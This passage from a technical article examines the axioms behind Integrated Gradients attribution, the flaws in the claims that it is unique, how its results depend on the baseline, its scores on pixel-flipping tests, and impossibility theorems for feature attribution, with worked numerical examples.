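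Taking absolute values makes IG violate the same two axioms, linearity and completeness. In the earlier four-pixel model, the IG values sum to 0.6, the difference in score between the image and a black image, but their absolute values sum to 2.6. *Playing the Network Backward* and Katakam ranked pixels by unsigned IG maps, so their comparisons do not test a method that satisfies all six axioms.

Sundararajan and colleagues treat completeness as a stronger form of Sensitivity(a). Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, point out that this holds for IG but not for every method. If only one pixel differs from the baseline, IG must give that pixel the whole difference in output, because it gives unchanged pixels nothing. Another method could give the whole difference to an unchanged pixel and still be complete.

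Completeness also depends on the network. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, showed that the original proof of completeness assumes too little about the score. Their version requires a limit on how fast the score can change and a gradient at almost every point of the path. The score $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has no gradient where its inputs are equal, which they are everywhere on the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Software that passes the whole gradient to one of two tied inputs returns attributions of 1 and 0, which satisfy completeness but violate symmetry.

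### Is IG the only method that satisfies them?

Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that the axioms come close to singling out IG. Their argument uses path methods, which replace IG's straight line with any route $\gamma(t)$ from the baseline to the image:

$$A_i^{\gamma}(f) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt$$

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses a theorem from economics about dividing the cost of a shared project among its participants to conclude that path methods are the only attribution methods that satisfy implementation invariance, Sensitivity(b), linearity and completeness. It also claims that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

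Sundararajan and colleagues allowed for averages over several paths, which can also satisfy every axiom. The best-known is the Shapley value, which switches one pixel at a time from its baseline value to its image value and averages the results over all possible orders. For the score $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, IG gives all the credit to $x_1$, while the Shapley value splits it equally. They found it somewhat subjective to prefer either answer. They objected to using the Shapley value for images because it takes a lot of computation and relies on mixtures of baseline and image pixels unlike anything in the training data.

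Neither uniqueness claim holds as stated. Lundstrom and colleagues noticed that the theorem, borrowed from economics, covers only costs that never fall as demand grows and cost shares that are never negative. A network's score can fall when a pixel gets brighter. Their counterexample is the score $x_1 x_2$, with baseline (0, 0) and image (1, 0), on a path that goes through (0, 1) and then (1, 1). Pixel 1 gets an attribution of 1 as it rises, because pixel 2 is then at 1. Pixel 2 gets −1 when it falls back to 0. The attributions sum to zero, as completeness requires. The method satisfies all four axioms in the claim, but the theorem allows only monotone paths, on which no pixel reverses direction, and averages of such paths.

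Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, attributions cannot be negative if the score never falls as pixels move from the baseline towards the image. Every method that satisfies it along with completeness, linearity and Sensitivity(b) is an average of monotone path methods, at least for smooth models. They extended the result to networks with ReLU and max functions, under some conditions on the paths. They left open whether the original four axioms allow anything other than averages of path methods.

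Lerma and Lucas found the gap in the symmetry claim. The axiom applies only to two pixels that match each other in both the baseline and the image, so a path can curve when two pixels differ in either one. One of their curved paths gives attributions of 0.271 and 0.229 for the score $x_1x_2$ at (0.5, 1) from a zero baseline, where IG gives 0.25 each. They call the example artificial and see no reason to abandon straight lines. Guided IG is a more practical example. Its path also curves, and Kapishnikov and colleagues proved that it preserves symmetry. However, its path depends on the model's gradients, so its attributions for the sum of two models need not equal the sum of its attributions for each.

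Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) proved in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other sets of axioms do single out IG. For example, among methods that use a single monotone path, only IG satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance. Affine scale invariance means that attributions don't change when an input changes units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, provided that the model and the baseline change with it. This requirement gives the path the same shape for every image and baseline, which rules out the curved path of Lerma and Lucas.

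Another of their results starts from simple products, such as the score $x_1^{100}x_2$, which equals $2^{101}$ at (2, 2). With a zero baseline, IG divides this score in proportion to the exponents, giving 100/101 to $x_1$ and 1/101 to $x_2$, while the Shapley value gives half to each. IG is the only method that divides credit by exponent and whose attributions behave smoothly as polynomials approximate the model. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn nevertheless think a single best attribution method is unlikely, and they expect other properties, suitable in other settings, to exclude IG.

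### What depends on the baseline and the path

All of these results take the baseline as given. For the score $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), with a baseline of $(a, b)$, IG gives

$$IG_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)(1+b), \qquad IG_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)(1+a)$$

Sarpong and Commey use two baselines for this example. With a baseline of (0, 0), each pixel gets 0.5. With (1, 0), pixel 1 gets 0 and pixel 2 gets 1. More generally, the pixel with the darker baseline value gets more credit. A baseline of (0, 0.5) gives pixel 1 0.75 and pixel 2 0.25, while (0.5, 0) gives them 0.25 and 0.75. These last two maps rank the pixels in opposite orders, yet both satisfy every axiom.

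Kavak and Wachinger show that changing the path between two fixed images cannot alter the total attribution, so whatever one pixel gains, others must lose. They also stress that the axioms guarantee consistent attributions along the chosen path but do not show that the path or its starting point was a good choice.

### From the axioms to a higher score

IG satisfies the axioms if its attributions keep their signs and it uses enough steps. It is harder to defend the claim that methods satisfying the axioms are more faithful, because researchers measure faithfulness in conflicting ways. The argument that IG should win at pixel flipping depends on both claims, and also assumes that a more faithful map does better on the test.

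*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* describes three common criteria and proves that any two of them can give opposite answers about which explanation of a prediction is better. It argues that the word "faithful" doesn't settle every choice, including which changes to the input should count. One of the criteria, explanation infidelity, is the average squared error when a map is used to predict how the score will respond to changes in the input.

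In the saturated toy model, the gradient is more faithful for small reductions in the input and IG for larger ones, though only IG satisfies Sensitivity(a). At an input of 2, the gradient is 0, so it predicts that lowering the input will have no effect. IG attributes 1 over a distance of 2, which predicts a drop of 0.5 per unit. The score actually stays at 1 until the input falls below 1, so the gradient's prediction is exact for any reduction up to 1. IG's prediction is exact for a reduction of 2, and the two errors are equal at a reduction of 4/3.

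Nor does completeness fix the order of the pixels. If the attributions must sum to 1.3, then 0.9 and 0.4 are as acceptable as 0.4 and 0.9. The other axioms settle the order only when pixels do not interact, so that the score is a sum of separate functions:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i g_i(x_i)$$

Linearity and Sensitivity(b) then ensure that pixel $i$ gets credit only from $g_i$, and completeness makes that credit equal to $g_i(x_i) - g_i(x'_i)$. If the test replaces pixels with their baseline values, removing pixel $i$ lowers the score by exactly this amount. The signed IG ranking is therefore the best possible, as it was for linear models.

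#### A saturated pixel

The score $f = \min(x_1, 1) + 0.1x_2$ at (2, 1) has this form. It is 1.1 before any pixel is flipped. The gradient attributes 0 to pixel 1 and 0.1 to pixel 2, while IG with a zero baseline attributes 1 to pixel 1 and 0.1 to pixel 2.

| What the test does | Gradient's order (2, 1) | Sum | IG's order (1, 2) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces pixels with zero | 1.0, 0 | 1.0 | 0.1, 0 | **0.1** |
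| Darkens pixels by 0.5 | 1.05, 1.05 | **2.10** | 1.1, 1.05 | 2.15 |

When the test replaces pixels with zero, IG scores much higher because it gives pixel 1 a nonzero attribution, while the gradient gives it zero. Sensitivity(a) was meant to prevent this failure. When the test only darkens pixels by 0.5, pixel 1 stays in the flat region and the gradient scores slightly higher.

#### Two pixels that need each other

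Interactions between pixels cause problems even when the baseline and the replacement value are the same. For $f = x_1x_2 + 0.6x_3$ at (1, 1, 1), with both set to zero, the score starts at 1.6. IG gives the pixels 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, while the gradient gives them 1, 1 and 0.6. If ties go to the lower-numbered pixel, IG ranks the pixels 3, 1, 2 and the gradient ranks them 1, 2, 3.

| Order | Scores after each flip | Deletion sum (lower is better) | Insertion sum (higher is better) |
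|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient: 1, 2, 3 | 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| IG: 3, 1, 2 | 1.0, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Best for deletion: 1, 3, 2 | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 2.2 |

The gradient scores better than IG if the test stops after one flip, but IG scores better over the full test. A random order averages 0.93 on deletion, so IG does slightly worse than chance even though it satisfies every axiom and has a matched baseline. The best order for deletion is also the worst for insertion, so no ranking is best on both tests.

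Symmetry keeps IG from producing the best deletion order. Pixels 1 and 2 are interchangeable, so a fair division gives them equal credit. But once pixel 1 is removed, removing pixel 2 changes nothing, so the best order removes pixel 2 last. A path method that raises pixel 2 to its full value before changing pixel 1 gives attributions of 1, 0 and 0.6, which produce this order. That method satisfies every axiom except symmetry preservation.

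No map with one number per pixel can predict the effect of every removal in this model. Removing pixel 1 or pixel 2 alone lowers the score by 1, so each would need an attribution of 1. Removing both also lowers the score by only 1, so the two attributions would have to sum to 1. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related limit for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and shows that attributions to groups can avoid it. Here, giving 1 to the pair and 0.6 to pixel 3 correctly predicts the effect of removing the pair, pixel 3 or all three.

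### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that completeness and linearity can make a map useless for some questions about the model. Suppose someone looks at a pixel's attribution and must decide whether the score rises or falls when that pixel gets slightly brighter. Let $p$ be the lowest probability of a correct answer over all models whose score rises, and $q$ the lowest over all models whose score falls. A coin toss gives $p + q = 1$. The main theorem shows that for any complete and linear method

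$$p + q \le 1$$

so no rule for reading the attribution can guarantee a better result than guessing. The same limit applies to any two patterns of behaviour near the image, such as a score that responds to the pixel and one that does not.

The theorem requires that, for the pixel in question, the baseline lie outside the range of small changes, or have some chance of doing so if it is random. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the image with straight-line behaviour elsewhere, which large enough ReLU networks can do. "Linear" has a narrower meaning here than in the earlier table. It means that if the score is a sum of one-pixel functions, each pixel's attribution must depend only on its own function. IG and the Shapley-based method SHAP both meet this requirement.

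A one-pixel example shows why. In the invented models below, the pixel is 0.8 in the image and 0 in the baseline, and the score changes linearly between the listed points.

| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 0.7 | Score at 0.8 | Score at 0.9 | IG | Signed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |

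Brightening the pixel raises model A's score and lowers model B's, but the pixel's IG attribution is 0.5 in both. Models A and C behave identically near the image but get different attributions. Completeness requires these results because, with a single pixel, the attribution must equal the score at the image minus the score at the baseline.

The same table shows that IG can still do well at pixel flipping despite the theorem. If the test sets the pixel to 0, the score drops by 0.5 in models A and B and does not change in model C, as the IG values imply. The signed gradient wrongly suggests that darkening the pixel would raise model B's score. The theorem covers small changes that stay away from the baseline, but a test whose replacement value equals the baseline moves each pixel all the way to it.

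IG satisfies completeness and linearity, and the theorem limits what a user can infer from the resulting attributions. Sarpong and Commey summarise the theorem too broadly, as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

#### How far the gradient escapes

If a single model has a gradient at the image, the gradient shows how the score responds to a small enough change. Bilodeau and colleagues also claim that one neighbourhood size works for every model in a class that may be very rich. This cannot be right as printed, because a model's score can be flat at the image and turn steep just inside the edge of the neighbourhood. The gradient can also fail for changes of a fixed size unless there is a limit on how quickly the slope varies.

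The main theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance on a simple class of models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that at $x = 1$ the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope at least a quarter of the time. They require the average of $x^n$ over the baselines to lie between one half and one, but this condition is not sufficient. With $n = 2$, the signs disagree only about 2% of the time for a single baseline of 0.8, compared with about 31% for baselines of 0.8 and −0.8 in equal proportion. The published bound holds if the baselines also average zero.

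Bilodeau and colleagues then tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three datasets of small images, with ten networks per dataset. They varied one feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether its attribution indicated either the direction of the effect or whether the effect was unusually large. IG and SHAP performed close to chance in almost every case. The gradient and SmoothGrad did much better on some tabular tasks, but on images every method, including the gradient, performed close to chance. The theorem therefore does not explain why gradient saliency sometimes outscores IG on pixel-flipping tests.

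### Arguments for and against the axiomatic approach

Defenders of IG can reply that the axioms describe a fair way to divide a model's score among its inputs, which is useful whether or not it produces the best removal order. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates insurance premiums, where the size of the score matters as well as the ranking. For one molecule in a chemistry model, they reported that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs −3%. Such percentages make sense only if the attributions sum to the score, which gradient saliency does not guarantee.

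A flawed test also cannot refute an axiom. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not tell whether a poor result came from unnatural test images, a faulty network or a bad attribution method. A low pixel-flipping score for IG could have any of these causes. But if the test is too unreliable for low scores to count against IG, then IG's good scores with other baselines are weak evidence in its favour.

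Those good scores show that the axioms don't prevent a method from outscoring gradient saliency. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the axioms carry over to random baselines with small adjustments. With 16 noise images, as in the earlier benchmark, completeness holds exactly relative to the model's average score on those images, but symmetry holds only approximately because interchangeable pixels receive different noise.

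Sceptics can answer that IG satisfies essentially the same axioms with black and noise baselines, yet scores far worse with black. The axioms cannot explain that gap or help anyone choose between the two baselines. Layer-wise relevance propagation had the best pixel-flipping scores in *Playing the Network Backward*, although Sundararajan and colleagues had shown that it breaks implementation invariance. That axiom is still reasonable, since two networks that compute the same function ought to have the same explanation, but the result shows that a method can rank pixels well without satisfying it.

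Sarpong and Commey say that which of two conflicting maps is correct is usually a question of which axioms one prefers. This is true when choosing between IG and the Shapley value, but not between two IG maps with different baselines. Those maps satisfy the same axioms, so the choice depends on which comparison the user cares about.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first and then, where possible, querying the model directly. Suppose a score can change by at most 1 when a pixel changes by 1, and someone wants to know whether a 5% change in the pixel can move the score by more than 1%. By their formula, five random trials detect such an effect at least 92% of the time and never report one that doesn't exist. The number of evaluations needed grows quickly with the number of pixels, and they estimate roughly 20,000 for ten pixels at once.
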